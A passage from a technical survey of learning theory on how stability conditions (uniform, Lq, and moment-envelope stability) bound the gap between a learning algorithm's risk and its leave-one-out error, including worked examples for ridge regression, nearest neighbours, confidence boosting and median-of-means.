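where ‖S‖ is the Euclidean length of the data written as one long vector, typically of order √n. In good cases a is of order 1/√n and b is zero or of order 1/n. The mean loss at a test point must also vary smoothly with that point.

If b = 0, the tail is Gaussian. Let aₙ be the bound on the gradient for samples of size n, and let c be the largest slope of the mean loss as the test point moves. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

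R ≤ R_loo + β_err + s(aₙ₋₁ + aₙ + c/√n)·√(2 ln(1/δ)).

This covers a simple case in which uniform stability failed, where the algorithm predicts every response by the average response and the loss is the absolute error. Here aₙ = 1/√n and c = 1, even though the responses and losses are unbounded. For 10,000 standard normal responses, the deviation is 0.074 at δ = 0.05 and 0.16 at δ = 0.000001.

If b > 0, the tail is Gaussian for moderate deviations and exponential for larger ones. The exponent for a deviation t of one component of R − R_loo is the smaller of

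t²/(8s²(a² + 2b²n·E‖Z‖²)) and t/(8s²b).

When a is of order 1/√n at every test point and b is of order 1/n, the change occurs at a deviation that does not depend on n, so it matters only if ln(1/δ) is comparable to n. The bound is weaker for squared error. When the prediction is the average response, a is 2|z|/√n, which grows with the size of the test response z. Averaging the bound over normally distributed z then gives a term of roughly n·exp(−c′t√n) for a constant c′, so the deviation is of order ln(n/δ)/√n. Some loss is expected here, since the square of a normal variable has only an exponential tail.

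For bounded losses, the gradient method can be weaker than uniform stability. One of Avelin and Viitasaari's examples is kernel density estimation, which estimates a density by placing a bump of width h at each data point and averaging the bumps. Leave-one-out estimates the average height of the fitted density at a fresh point. The gradient is of order 1/(h²√n), so the gradient method's bound tends to zero if nh⁴ → ∞. The bumps have bounded height, and replacing one point changes the fitted density by at most order 1/(nh) everywhere, so the bound from McDiarmid's inequality tends to zero if only nh² → ∞. For standard normal data with normal bumps, h = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, McDiarmid's inequality gives a deviation of 0.15, while the gradient method gives 1.8.

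The logarithmic Sobolev inequality also excludes many kinds of data, because it fails for heavy tails and for variables with two separate values, such as class labels. A smooth function can equal 0 around one value and 1 around the other, so it has positive entropy but zero gradient at both. Since the inequality fails for class labels and the 0–1 loss is not smooth, the method suits regression better than classification.

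### Linear regression

The analysis of ordinary least squares needs an exceptional set as well as smoothness. Let the responses be a linear function of x plus noise, with x and the noise independent standard normal variables, and let the loss be the absolute error. The estimated slope has Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² in its denominator. If the xᵢ lie very close together, a tiny movement of one point can greatly change the fitted line, so the gradient has no global bound.

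Avelin and Viitasaari restrict the data to samples with ‖S‖ ≤ 3√n, Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ≥ n/2 and no xᵢ² above n/64. On this set, R − R_loo changes by at most a constant times 1/√n per unit of movement in the data. The probability of a sample outside the set is at most of order n·exp(−cn), and it enters the bound as an added term, as in the inequality of Combes. For every fixed ε and all sufficiently large n, they obtain

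P(R − R_loo > ε) ≤ Cn·exp(−cn).

The constants make this a purely asymptotic result. Restricting the data to the good set makes the examples dependent, and the theorem that handles this dependence multiplies s² by about 91,000. The proof also bounds the movement of the slope by 888/√n. With these constants, the sub-Gaussian scale falls below 0.1 only when the sample contains more than seven trillion examples.

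Avelin and Viitasaari also simulated linear regression with a slope of 5 and sample sizes from 10 to 490. The logarithm of the probability that |R − R_loo| exceeds 0.02 fell roughly linearly with n, as expected under an exponential bound. However, the absolute value of standard normal noise has a standard deviation of 0.60, so the leave-one-out error has a standard deviation of about 0.027 even at n = 490. By the central limit theorem, it differs from the risk by more than 0.02 on about 46 per cent of samples of that size. The simulation is consistent with the theorem, but deviations this common cannot show whether the tail is exponential or polynomial.

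## Controlling the moments of the stability

The Lq stability coefficients cover the range between hypothesis stability and uniform stability. The coefficient of order p, β_p, is the L_p norm of the change in loss at a fresh point when one example is deleted. How fast β_p grows with p determines what kind of tail bound one can prove for R − R_loo.

### From the moments of one change to the moments of the gap

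Celisse and Guedj start from a version of the Efron–Stein inequality for higher moments. For every function F of n independent examples and every p ≥ 2,

‖F − E[F]‖_p ≤ √(2κp) · (‖Σᵢ (F(S) − F(Sⁱ))²‖_{p/2})^(1/2), with κ ≤ 1.271.

If F is symmetric, the triangle inequality bounds the right-hand side by √(2κpn) times the p-th moment norm of a single change F(S) − F(Sⁱ).

For F = R − R_loo, this change has three parts. The risk moves by at most 2β_p in the p-th moment norm, and so do the losses on the other n−1 examples, ignoring the difference between sample sizes n and n−1. The loss on the replaced example has weight 1/n and moves by D_p, the norm of the difference between the losses at two independent test points. Hence

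‖R − R_loo − E[R − R_loo]‖_p ≤ √(2κpn) · (4β_p + D_p/n).

Celisse and Guedj bound R and R_loo separately, which changes only the constants. Taking p = ln(1/δ), as in the moment-growth rule, gives for δ below e^(−2), with probability at least 1−δ,

|R − R_loo| ≤ β_err + e·√(2κpn) · (4β_p + D_p/n).

The dependence on δ comes from the factor √p and the growth of β_p and D_p. When D_p grows no faster than nβ_p, the possibilities are as follows.

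| Growth of β_p with p | Example | Dependence on δ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Uniform stability | √ln(1/δ) |
| √p | Ridge regression, squared responses sub-Gaussian | ln(1/δ) |
| p | Ridge regression, normal responses | ln(1/δ)^(3/2) |
| Infinite beyond some order p | Averaging heavy-tailed responses | δ^(−1/p) |

The moment bound has worse constants than McDiarmid's. With β = 1/n, M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the moment bound is 0.38, compared with 0.061 for the uniform stability bound.

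### Ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a linear predictor ⟨w, x⟩ by least squares with the penalty λ‖w‖². Celisse and Guedj proved that if the features have length at most b, then β_p is at most a constant times ‖Y‖²_{2p}/n, even when the responses are unbounded. The constant grows like 1/λ³ as λ falls.

The convexity argument for uniform stability gives a better constant if it keeps the actual prediction errors instead of replacing them with their worst-case values. Let N² be the mean squared response in the sample. The weights never exceed N/√λ in length, because zero weights would otherwise give a lower objective. Deleting Zᵢ, with weight 1/n on each remaining example, therefore moves the weights by at most (b/(λn))·(|Yᵢ| + bN/√λ). Multiplying by the slope of the loss at a fresh point and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

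β_p ≤ (2b²/(λn)) · (1 + b/√λ)² · ‖Y‖²_{2p}.

This bound replaces the largest response B in the earlier uniform stability bound with the moment norm ‖Y‖_{2p}. If the responses are bounded, β_p stays bounded as p grows. For normal responses, ‖Y‖²_{2p} grows like p.

Celisse and Guedj therefore state deviations of order √(ln(1/δ)/n) for bounded responses and ln(1/δ)^(3/2)/√n for sub-Gaussian ones. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári found a mistake in the proof. Celisse and Guedj dropped the difference between the two responses when comparing the squared errors at two test points, so their bound on D_p tends to zero as λ grows. But when λ is very large, every prediction is almost zero and the loss is almost Y², which still varies from one example to the next. A correct bound is D_p ≤ 2(1 + b/√λ)²·‖Y‖²_{2p}. It grows with p at the same rate as the bound on β_p, so the correction changes the published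 constants but not the two orders.

### An exponential inequality for deletions

Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári take a different route and bound the exponential moments of F directly. For each i, let Fᵢ be any function of the sample without Zᵢ, and let

V = Σᵢ (F(S) − Fᵢ(S∖i))².

The variance of F is at most E[V], because the conditional mean of F given the other examples is closer to F in mean square than any other function of them. The exponential version requires |F − Fᵢ| ≤ 1. Then for 0 < λ ≤ 1 and θ > 0 with λθ < 1,

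ln E[exp(λ(F − E[F]))] ≤ (λθ/(1 − λθ)) · ln E[exp(λV/θ)].

So F has light tails if V has them. The proof resembles Herbst's argument for smooth functions, with V in place of the squared gradient:

1. A general inequality for independent examples, together with e^u − u − 1 ≤ u² for u ≤ 1, gives Ent(exp(λF)) ≤ λ²·E[V·exp(λF)].
2. The right-hand side contains a product of two dependent variables. An inequality of Massart separates them and bounds λ·E[V·exp(λF)] by θ times the sum of Ent(exp(λF)) and E[exp(λF)]·ln E[exp(λV/θ)].
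3. Solving for the entropy and dividing by λ²·E[exp(λF)] bounds the derivative of ln E[exp(λF)]/λ. Integrating from zero gives the result.

Earlier exponential versions measured the effect of replacing an example. Deleting an example fits the leave-one-out error better and requires no new data.

To turn this into a tail bound, they assume that V is sub-gamma. A mean-zero variable X is sub-gamma with parameters v and c if ln E[exp(λX)] ≤ λ²v/(2(1 − cλ)) for 0 < λ < 1/c, and likewise for −X. Its deviations at failure probability δ are of order √(v·ln(1/δ)) + c·ln(1/δ). If V − E[V] has this property, then for every a > 0, with probability at least 1−δ,

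|F − E[F]| ≤ 2√((E[V] + a²v/2)·ln(2/δ)) + (2/3)(ac + 1/a)·ln(2/δ).

The free parameter a comes from applying the inequality to aF instead of F. A typical choice is one divided by the standard deviation of F, so a is often of order √n.

This rescaling leaves a gap in the proof, because the inequality then requires a·|F − Fᵢ| ≤ 1, which losses between 0 and 1 do not guarantee when a is large. The replacement form of the inequality has no such restriction, and Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári use it to extend their theorem to unbounded losses. This extension also closes the gap for bounded losses, but with larger constants.

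### The growth condition and its price

For the leave-one-out error, the natural choice of Fᵢ drops the i-th loss and trains all the other predictors without Zᵢ. The moments of V then depend on the stability coefficients and on the size of the loss. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári assume that for some constants u and w and every whole number k ≥ 1,

2n·β_{4k}² + (2/n)·‖L₁‖²_{4k} ≤ max(√(ku), kw),

where L₁ is again the loss on the first example after training without it. Since the left-hand side contains the square of the coefficient, β_p may grow as fast as √p. Their Theorem 6 then states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

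|R − R_loo| ≤ β₁ + 4√((nβ₂² + C₁)·ln(4/δ)) + C₂·ln(4/δ),

with C₁ = 2.2a²u + 1.07a²w² and C₂ = (4/3)(1.46aw + 1/a). Here β₂ is the coefficient for sample size n−1.

When u is at most w², choosing a to balance the terms makes the coefficient of ln(4/δ) of order √w. This coefficient is usually of order 1/√n even for a fixed predictor, because w also has to cover the noise in the test losses. The paper's simplified bound puts the logarithm under the square root, but the derivation and the accompanying discussion both have the logarithm itself. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári leave open whether the logarithm can be reduced to √ln(1/δ) for losses in [0,1].

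The constants are slightly too small, but correcting them does not change the orders. The proof bounds E[V] by 2nβ₂² + (2/n)·E[L₁²], and the theorem keeps only nβ₂².

Getting an exponential tail adds the term √n·β₂ to the bound. This term tends to zero only if β₂ falls faster than 1/√n, whereas Chebyshev's bound tends to zero whenever β₁ does. The condition is especially hard to meet under the 0–1 loss, where β₂ = √β₁, because the term becomes √(nβ₁) and β₁ must fall faster than 1/n. For five nearest neighbours, the estimate of nβ₁ is 3.57 at every sample size, and the bound computed from it never falls below 7.

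Much of this price comes from applying an Efron–Stein inequality to R − R_loo as a whole, which introduces the same factor √n as McDiarmid's inequality did under uniform stability. In 2023 Yuan and Li obtained nearly optimal rates for Lq-stable algorithms. The block argument of Bousquet and colleagues suggests why this is possible. It works with moment norms throughout, so β_p can take the place of the uniform coefficient. For a loss of at most M, the p-th moment norm of R − R_loo is then of order

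p·β_p·ln n + M√(p/n).

At a fixed p, it is enough for β_p to fall faster than 1/ln n, but for small δ the growth of β_p with p matters as much as before.

### Unbounded responses

Ridge regression with unbounded responses is not uniformly stable, but it can satisfy the growth condition. Since β_p is of order ‖Y‖²_{2p}/n, the condition requires ‖Y‖²_{2p} to grow no faster than √p. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári give the example Y = sign(G)√|G|, where G is standard normal. The resulting bound shrinks like 1/√n, and they describe it as the first for the leave-one-out error of ridge regression that allows unbounded responses. They also mention the alternative of treating samples with very large responses separately, which adds a factor of ln n and leads to larger constants.

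The exponential inequality covers fewer distributions than the moment inequality. It excludes normal responses, because ‖Y‖²_{2p} then grows like p. Normal responses require the moment bound, which gives ln(1/δ)^(3/2). Where the exponential inequality applies, its dependence on δ is no better than that of the moment bound, which then also grows no faster than ln(1/δ).

The published bound is also numerically weak. With b = 1, λ = 1, n = 10,000 and the responses ±√|G|, the bound is about 12 at δ = 0.05, while always predicting zero has a risk of only 0.8. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 160 million examples. The bound grows like 1/λ³ for small λ, which Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári attribute to their simplified analysis rather than to ridge regression itself.

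### Why rare failures violate the growth condition

The hash rule, which returns a bad predictor on a random set of samples of probability q, has

β_p = (2q(1−q))^(1/p).

For small q, the low-order coefficients are small, but β_p tends to 1 as p grows.

The growth condition still holds in a formal sense, since β_p never exceeds 1 and the right-hand side of the condition grows without limit. What matters is the size of the constants. Let ε = 2q(1−q). The left-hand side contains 2n·ε^(1/(2k)), and dividing this by k gives a maximum near k = ln(1/ε)/2, so w has to be about

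4n/(e·ln(1/ε)).

With n = 10,000 and q = 1/n, w is about 1,700. The coefficient C₂ is then greater than 130 for every choice of a, although the gap between risk and leave-one-out error never exceeds 1. Using u instead of w makes the bound even larger. Since w is of order n/ln(1/ε), the bound is informative only if ε is exponentially small in n.

The same calculation applies to every classifier under the 0–1 loss, where β₁ determines all the other coefficients. Theorem 6 is therefore useful mainly for losses that change by small amounts, such as those in regression.

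### A rule with no training errors

Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári also use a classifier, adapted from Kutin and Niyogi, to show that these coefficients cannot control the empirical error. Points are uniform on [0, 1], and a fixed share of the labels, say 30 per cent, is negative. Their classifier, a short-range nearest-neighbour rule, copies the label of the closest training point if that point lies within a distance d, and otherwise predicts a positive label. The distance d shrinks faster than 1/n.

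As with the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule, the empirical error is always zero. The points within distance d of a training point cover at most a fraction 2dn of the interval, and the rule predicts a positive label everywhere else. Its risk is therefore within 2dn of 0.3. Deleting a training point can change predictions only within distance d of that point, so β₁ ≤ 2d. The algorithm is very stable, but its empirical error badly underestimates its risk.

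The leave-one-out error does not have this problem. When a training point is left out, there is almost never another training point in range, so the rule gets nearly all the negative examples wrong. Theorem 6 does not imply that R_loo is consistent here, although Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári conclude that it does, because the coefficients have the same form as those of the hash rule. With n = 10,000 and d = 1/n², C₂ is above 90.

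The conclusion is nevertheless correct, and the geometry of neighbours gives a direct proof. On a line, a point is the nearest neighbour of at most two others, so replacing a training point changes at most five of the n leave-one-out losses. McDiarmid's inequality and the narrow range of the risk then give, with probability at least 1−δ,

|R − R_loo| ≤ 4nd + 5√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For the same n and d, this is 0.068 at δ = 0.05 and 0.135 at δ = 0.000001. The tail is exponential because each training point affects few others, a property the Lq coefficients do not measure.

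For the empirical error, Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári add a second family of coefficients, the moment norms of the change at the deleted example,

β_pt,p = ‖ℓ(A(S), Zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S∖i), Zᵢ)‖_p.

The first of these is the pointwise hypothesis stability from the Chebyshev bound. The proof requires a bound on how much the loss at a training example Zᵢ changes when another example Zⱼ is removed. This takes three steps: remove Zᵢ, remove Zⱼ, and put Zᵢ back. The first and last steps remove or restore the test point, so each contributes β_pt,p, while the middle step contributes β_p. The growth condition therefore covers both families, and the bound includes β_pt,1 as well as β₁. For the short-range rule, β_pt,p is close to 0.3^(1/p), which does not shrink with n.

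### Only finitely many moments

Heavy-tailed data have no exponential moments, and their moment norms are infinite beyond some order. *Algorithmic Stability Unleashed* (Li et al., 2024) covers an intermediate case, in which all moments exist but may grow like any fixed power of p. If only moments up to order p exist, Celisse and Guedj's inequality combined with Markov's inequality still gives a deviation of order √n·β_p·δ^(−1/p). *Stability beyond bounded differences* (Lei, Bonnerjee et al., 2026) shows that under a stricter assumption most of this deviation has a Gaussian tail.

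They assume that replacing Zᵢ with an independent copy Zᵢ′ changes F by at most Hᵢ(Zᵢ, Zᵢ′), where Hᵢ has a finite p-th moment for some p ≥ 2. Then for every t > 0,

P(|F − E[F]| > t) ≤ c₁·Σᵢ E[Hᵢ^p]/t^p + 2·exp(−c₂t²/Σᵢ E[Hᵢ²]),

with c₁ = 3(1 + 2/p)^p and c₂ = 2/((p+2)²·e^p). In terms of δ, with probability at least 1−δ,

|F − E[F]| ≤ √(ln(4/δ)·Σᵢ E[Hᵢ²]/c₂) + (2c₁·Σᵢ E[Hᵢ^p]/δ)^(1/p).

The proof sets a threshold proportional to t for the differences Dᵢ from the Efron–Stein and McDiarmid inequalities. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that any Dᵢ exceeds it, which gives the polynomial term. Differences below the threshold are bounded, so they have exponential moments, which give the Gaussian term.

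The envelope Hᵢ may depend only on the two exchanged examples and must hold for every choice of the other n−1, because the proof needs a bound on the moments of Dᵢ that holds whatever the earlier examples were. This is stricter than a condition on β_p, which averages over the whole sample. For the hash rule, almost any exchange can turn a good hash into a bad one if the other numbers have the right sum. The envelope is therefore 1 for almost every pair, and the inequality is no better than McDiarmid's. The theorem relaxes uniform stability for individually extreme examples, but it does not help with algorithms that fail on rare combinations of ordinary examples.

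For the leave-one-out error Lei and colleagues need two such envelopes. In the notation used here, replacing a training example changes the loss by at most γ·H(Zᵢ, Zᵢ′) at every test point, and moving the test point from z to z′ changes it by at most γ′·G(z, z′). A replacement then moves R − R_loo by at most 2γH + γ′G/n, so, up to constants that depend on p, with probability at least 1−δ,

|R − R_loo| ≤ β_err + (√n·γ‖H‖₂ + γ′‖G‖₂/√n)·√ln(1/δ) + (n^(1/p)·γ‖H‖_p + n^(1/p−1)·γ′‖G‖_p)·δ^(−1/p).

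The January draft of the paper has R(n) − R(n−1), the difference between the mean risks at sample sizes n and n−1, in place of β_err in this bound. It should be the absolute value of that difference, since the mean risk usually falls as the sample grows. A remark in the draft also gives the Gaussian term for the empirical error a factor of ln(1/δ), but the draft's own theorem implies √ln(1/δ). The slides for the version published at ICML, *Stability analysis under Finite Lp Moments* (Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues, 2026), also have √ln(1/δ).

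For a fixed δ, the bound tends to zero if γ falls faster than 1/√n and γ′ grows more slowly than √n. Lei and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which weaker assumptions on the tails require stronger stability. If γ is of order 1/n, the Gaussian term dominates until δ falls to about n^(1−p/2), up to constants and logarithms. For p = 4 this threshold is 1/n, which is also where Catoni's bound for the mean of data with finite kurtosis changes form.

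### A polynomial tail that comes from the data

The algorithm that always predicts the average response satisfies these conditions when the loss is the absolute error. Replacing a response Y with Y′ changes R − R_loo by at most 3|Y − Y′|/n, whatever the other responses are. If the responses have heavy tails, the theorem of Lei and colleagues applies, but McDiarmid's inequality and the logarithmic Sobolev inequality do not.

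Here the power of 1/δ is real. Suppose one response in the sample is as large as nt, and the others are of ordinary size. The average moves by about t, which affects the risk and the other n−1 leave-one-out losses in nearly the same way. But the loss on the outlier itself is about nt, and with weight 1/n it adds t to the leave-one-out error alone. The gap is therefore about t. If P(|Y| > y) falls like y^(−ν) with ν > 2, the probability of such an outlier is of order n·(nt)^(−ν). Setting this equal to δ gives

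t ≈ n^(1/ν−1)·δ^(−1/ν),

which matches the polynomial term of the theorem as p approaches ν.

The constants are again large. With four finite moments, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the Gaussian term alone is 2.8 times the standard deviation of the responses, and reducing the term to a tenth of the standard deviation takes about eight million examples. The constant also grows exponentially with p, so assuming more moments than necessary makes the Gaussian term larger.

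For data with fewer than two moments, Lei and colleagues prove a companion inequality. If the envelopes have a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2, then for every Q ≥ 1,

P(|F − E[F]| > t) ≤ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ > t/Q) + 2·(e·Q^(p−1)·Σᵢ E[Hᵢ^p]/t^p)^Q.

If Q is large enough, the first term dominates for large t, and the bound falls at the same rate as the tail of the envelopes.

Lei and colleagues also tested for a polynomial tail by simulation. They fitted ridge regression with five features to 50,000 simulated samples of 500 or 1,000 examples each. The noise was the difference of two Pareto variables, whose tails fall like y^(−ν), so the squared error has finite moments only below order ν/2. They divided the probability that |R − R_emp| exceeds t by the probability that it exceeds 1.5t. As t increases, this ratio grows without limit under a Gaussian tail, but under a polynomial tail of order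 ν/2 it approaches 1.5^(ν/2), which is 1.56 for ν = 2.2 and 2.44 for ν = 4.4. In both cases the simulated ratio rose and then levelled off near the predicted value.

The simulation confirms that the tail is polynomial, but it only weakly tests the stability part of the theorem. With five features and at least 500 examples, changing one example barely changes the fitted weights, so most of the gap comes from averaging heavy-tailed squared errors. A predictor fixed in advance would show the same limiting ratio. Ridge regression with squared error and unbounded responses does not strictly satisfy the envelope condition, because the change in loss at a test point grows with the response there. For ν = 2.2, the squared error also lacks the two finite moments that the main theorem requires.

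## Improving confidence by repeating the training, and when that is unnecessary

The bounds so far apply to a given algorithm trained on the whole sample. An analyst who is free to change the procedure can get logarithmic dependence on δ without any stability condition by setting aside some examples for testing and, if necessary, training more than once.

### Testing on held-out examples

Train the algorithm on n−k examples and let R_hold be the predictor's average loss on the other k. Once the training part is fixed, so is the predictor, and its losses on the test examples are independent values between 0 and M. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

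|R − R_hold| ≤ M√(ln(2/δ)/(2k)).

With M = 1 and k = 1,000 held-out examples, the deviation is 0.043 at δ = 0.05 and 0.085 at δ = 0.000001. For five nearest neighbours and 10,000 examples, the Chebyshev bound for the leave-one-out error was 0.150 at δ = 0.05. A held-out set of 82 examples gives the same guarantee. About 500 held-out examples are enough to match even the exponential bound for uniform stability β = 1/n, which was 0.061.

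Holding out k examples for testing leaves n−k for training, and R is the risk of the predictor trained on those n−k. Many analysts retrain on the whole sample after testing, but the guarantee does not cover the new predictor. Under the hash rule, retraining draws a new hash, so the test result gives no information about the final predictor. Uniform stability limits the change in risk to about kβ, but for n = 10,000, k = 1,000 and β = 1/n, this is 0.1, which is larger than the deviation.

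### Choosing among independent runs

Repeating the training makes a bad final predictor less likely, whereas a held-out set alone only detects one. Suppose the mean risk after training on m examples is at most r. We split the data into K separate training parts of m examples each and a test part of k examples, train once on each training part, and keep the predictor with the lowest average test loss.

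By Markov's inequality, each run has a risk of at most 2r with probability at least 1/2. The training parts share no examples, so the runs are independent, and all K exceed 2r with probability at most 2^(−K). With K = log₂(2/δ), rounded up, this is at most δ/2. Hoeffding's inequality, with failure probability δ/(2K) for each predictor, puts all K test averages within

ε = M√(ln(4K/δ)/(2k))

of the corresponding risks. The chosen predictor's test average is no higher than that of a good run, so with probability at least 1−δ its risk is at most 2r + 2ε.

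*Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for L_2-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Yuan and Li, 2022) traces this technique, known as confidence boosting, to Schapire's 1990 work. It works well for the hash rule. If one run fails with probability 0.0001, two independent runs both fail with probability 0.00000001.

For the one-inclusion graph algorithm, r = d/(m+1). The table takes d = 10 and 10,000 examples, half for training and half for choosing.

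| δ | Runs | Examples per run | Markov bound, one run on all examples | Bound with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 833 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 11 | 454 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.000001 | 21 | 238 | 1,000 | 0.17 |

At δ = 0.05, repetition makes the bound worse. At the smaller values, it turns a vacuous bound into an informative one.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful here because the 0–1 loss of a predictor with a small risk also has a small variance. An inequality that takes the variance into account shows that the test part can distinguish a risk of 2r from one several times larger, except with a probability that falls exponentially in rk. With half the sample for testing, rk is about dK, which is large enough, so the chosen predictor's risk is of order

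(d/n)·log(1/δ).

Aden-Ali and colleagues attribute this bound to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, and compare it with the optimal order (d + log(1/δ))/n. The logarithm multiplies d because each run trains on only about 1/log(1/δ) of the data. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the two orders are 0.0069 and 0.0017. Their ratio never exceeds the smaller of d and ln(1/δ). The one-inclusion algorithm needs repetition or a similar change because, with unfavourable choices of arrows, its error can actually grow in proportion to 1/δ.

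### Median-of-means

The same idea gives a good estimate of the mean μ of a distribution with variance σ² and possibly heavy tails. Here we take the median of the estimates instead of testing them on held-out data, because a held-out average would have the same heavy tails as the estimates themselves.

Split n values into K blocks of equal size and average each block. A block average has variance Kσ²/n, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses μ by more than 2σ√(K/n) with probability at most 1/4. The median of the block averages can miss by more than that only if at least half of the blocks do. The blocks are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−2K(1/2 − 1/4)²) = exp(−K/8). With K = 8 ln(1/δ), therefore, the median lies within

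σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

of μ with probability at least 1−δ. Chebyshev's inequality for the ordinary average of 10,000 values gives 0.045σ at δ = 0.05 and 10σ at δ = 0.000001, while median-of-means gives 0.10σ and 0.21σ. As with repeated training, the analyst has to choose δ first, because it determines the number of blocks.

### Algorithms with internal randomness

Markov's inequality requires a nonnegative variable. To bound the gap between risk and empirical error in this way, one needs a bound on the mean of |R − R_emp|, because in the mean of R − R_emp positive and negative gaps can cancel. Yuan and Li give such a bound for randomized algorithms:

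E|R − R_emp| ≤ 3γ₂ + 2M/√n.

Here γ₂ is the root mean square change in loss when a new example replaces one in the sample and the algorithm's random choices stay the same. Their definition averages over a fresh test point. This is not enough, because the nearest-neighbour rule has γ₂ ≤ √(2/n) but violates the bound when labels are noisy. Like other bounds on the empirical error, this one needs a pointwise condition. Their main application is stochastic gradient descent, which updates the predictor using one randomly chosen example at a time. It is unaffected because their assumptions limit how far the parameters move, and hence how much the loss changes at every point.

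Their procedure, a form of subbagging, divides the whole sample into K parts and runs the algorithm on each with fresh random choices. It keeps the run whose error on its own part is closest to its error on the rest of the sample. For K ≥ 2 ln(4/δ), the gap between the chosen predictor's risk and its average loss on the whole sample is then of order

(γ₂ + M√(K/n))/K + M√(ln(K/δ)/n),

where γ₂ refers to samples of size n/K. For stochastic gradient descent on smooth convex losses, with step sizes proportional to 1/√t and about n steps, the bound is of order √(ln n/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

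Much of this guarantee comes from held-out testing, because the chosen predictor is trained on only a 1/K share of the sample and tested on the rest. Even without stability, the first term could be at most M/K, or 0.06 for δ = 0.001 and M = 1.

A predictor can have a small gap and still have a high risk. Under the hash rule, a bad predictor errs on every training and test example, so its gap is zero and this procedure may well choose it. To bound the risk, Yuan and Li instead choose the run with the lowest held-out error.

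The repeated runs can share the same training data if only the algorithm's random choices can cause a bad result. In *L2-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (2023), Yuan and Li assumed that when one training example is replaced, the mean squared change in loss over the random choices is at most γ² for every sample, replacement and test point. The generalization gap, averaged over the random choices, is then of order γ·ln n·ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1−δ over the sample. To get a bound that also holds with high probability over the random choices, they run the algorithm K ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) times on the same training data and use held-out data to choose one of the outputs.

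Each run can now train on most of the sample, but a small test part makes the sampling term larger. If 1 per cent of the examples are used for testing, that term is about ten times M√(ln(K/δ)/n). Choosing among the runs adds little, because it only replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ), which increases the term by about 18 per cent at δ = 0.001.

### When repetition fails or changes the question

In noisy problems, the quantity to bound is usually the excess risk over the best predictor in a reference class. An improper learner, such as exponential weights, may return a predictor outside the class, so its excess risk can be negative, in which case Markov's inequality does not apply.

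For example, suppose the excess risk is 0.01 with probability 0.95 and −0.19 with probability 0.05. Its mean is zero, but only one run in twenty does at least as well as the best predictor in the class. The probability that ten runs all do worse is 0.60, whereas it would be 0.001 if each run had an even chance of doing at least as well. Reducing the probability to 0.001 takes 135 runs, each on less than a hundredth of the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues point to a real case, Forster and Warmuth's algorithm for linear regression. Its analysis uses the same leave-one-out argument as that of the one-inclusion algorithm, but with noisy responses its risk can be of constant order with at least constant probability.

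When repetition works, the guarantee applies to the predictor that the whole procedure returns. It does not imply that the original algorithm, trained once on all n examples, has a light tail, or that its leave-one-out error is close to its risk. Yuan and Li acknowledged in 2022 that their bounds apply only to one of the runs, which uses part of the sample.

### Strongly convex losses

For one important family of algorithms, a better analysis showed that the original predictor already has a logarithmic dependence on δ. These algorithms choose the vector ŵ with the lowest empirical error from a closed convex set W, which may be infinite-dimensional. Each loss is L-Lipschitz, so moving w by a distance s changes the loss by at most Ls. Each loss is also λ-strongly convex, meaning that subtracting (λ/2)‖w‖² leaves it convex. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to a convex loss makes it strongly convex.

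Under these assumptions, and with W bounded, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, in *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2009), proved that with probability at least 1−δ

R(ŵ) − R* ≤ 4L²/(λnδ),

where R* is the lowest risk in W. A convexity argument like the one for kernel methods shows that replacing an example changes the loss at every point by at most γ = 4L²/(λn). The mean of R(ŵ) − R_emp(ŵ) is therefore at most γ. The mean of R_emp(ŵ) is at most R*, because the best fixed vector w* has mean empirical error R* and ŵ never has a higher empirical error than w*. The mean excess risk is thus at most γ. Since ŵ belongs to W, its excess risk is never negative, and Markov's inequality completes the proof.

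Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suspected that log(1/δ) could replace 1/δ but left the question open. They noted that confidence boosting gives logarithmic dependence only for "a different learning rule". The exponential bounds from uniform stability did not settle the question either, because their sampling term, M√(ln(1/δ)/n), is much larger than 1/n.

The standard alternative, showing that empirical error and risk are close for every vector in W at once, can fail here. In one example, each training point reveals each of w's infinitely many coordinates with probability 1/2, and the loss is the length of the revealed part of w plus (λ/2)‖w‖². However large the sample, some coordinate is never revealed, and a vector of length t along that coordinate has an empirical error t/2 below its risk.

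Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, answered the question up to a factor ln n. They assume the same Lipschitz property and strong convexity on a closed convex set. For the exact minimizer, the excess risk is, with probability at least 1−δ, of order

L²·ln n·ln(1/δ)/(λn).

They avoid the large sampling term by comparing the losses of ŵ with those of w*. By the Lipschitz property, the mean squared difference between the losses of w and w* is at most L²‖w − w*‖². By strong convexity, the excess risk of w is at least (λ/2)‖w − w*‖². Together these give

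E[(ℓ(w, Z) − ℓ(w*, Z))²] ≤ B·(R(w) − R*), with B = 2L²/λ.

This is a Bernstein condition: the closer a vector's risk is to the optimum, the less noisy the comparison. If the excess risk is x and the stability term is s, the argument leads, up to constants, to

x ≤ s + √(Bx·ln(1/δ)/n).

The square root is at most x/2 + B·ln(1/δ)/(2n), so x ≤ 2s + B·ln(1/δ)/n. The sampling term now shrinks like 1/n, and the factor ln n comes only from s, for which the proof uses the stability theory available in 2021.

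In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed that factor by applying their concentration theorem to the lowest empirical error in W. With probability at least 1−δ, every exact minimizer satisfies

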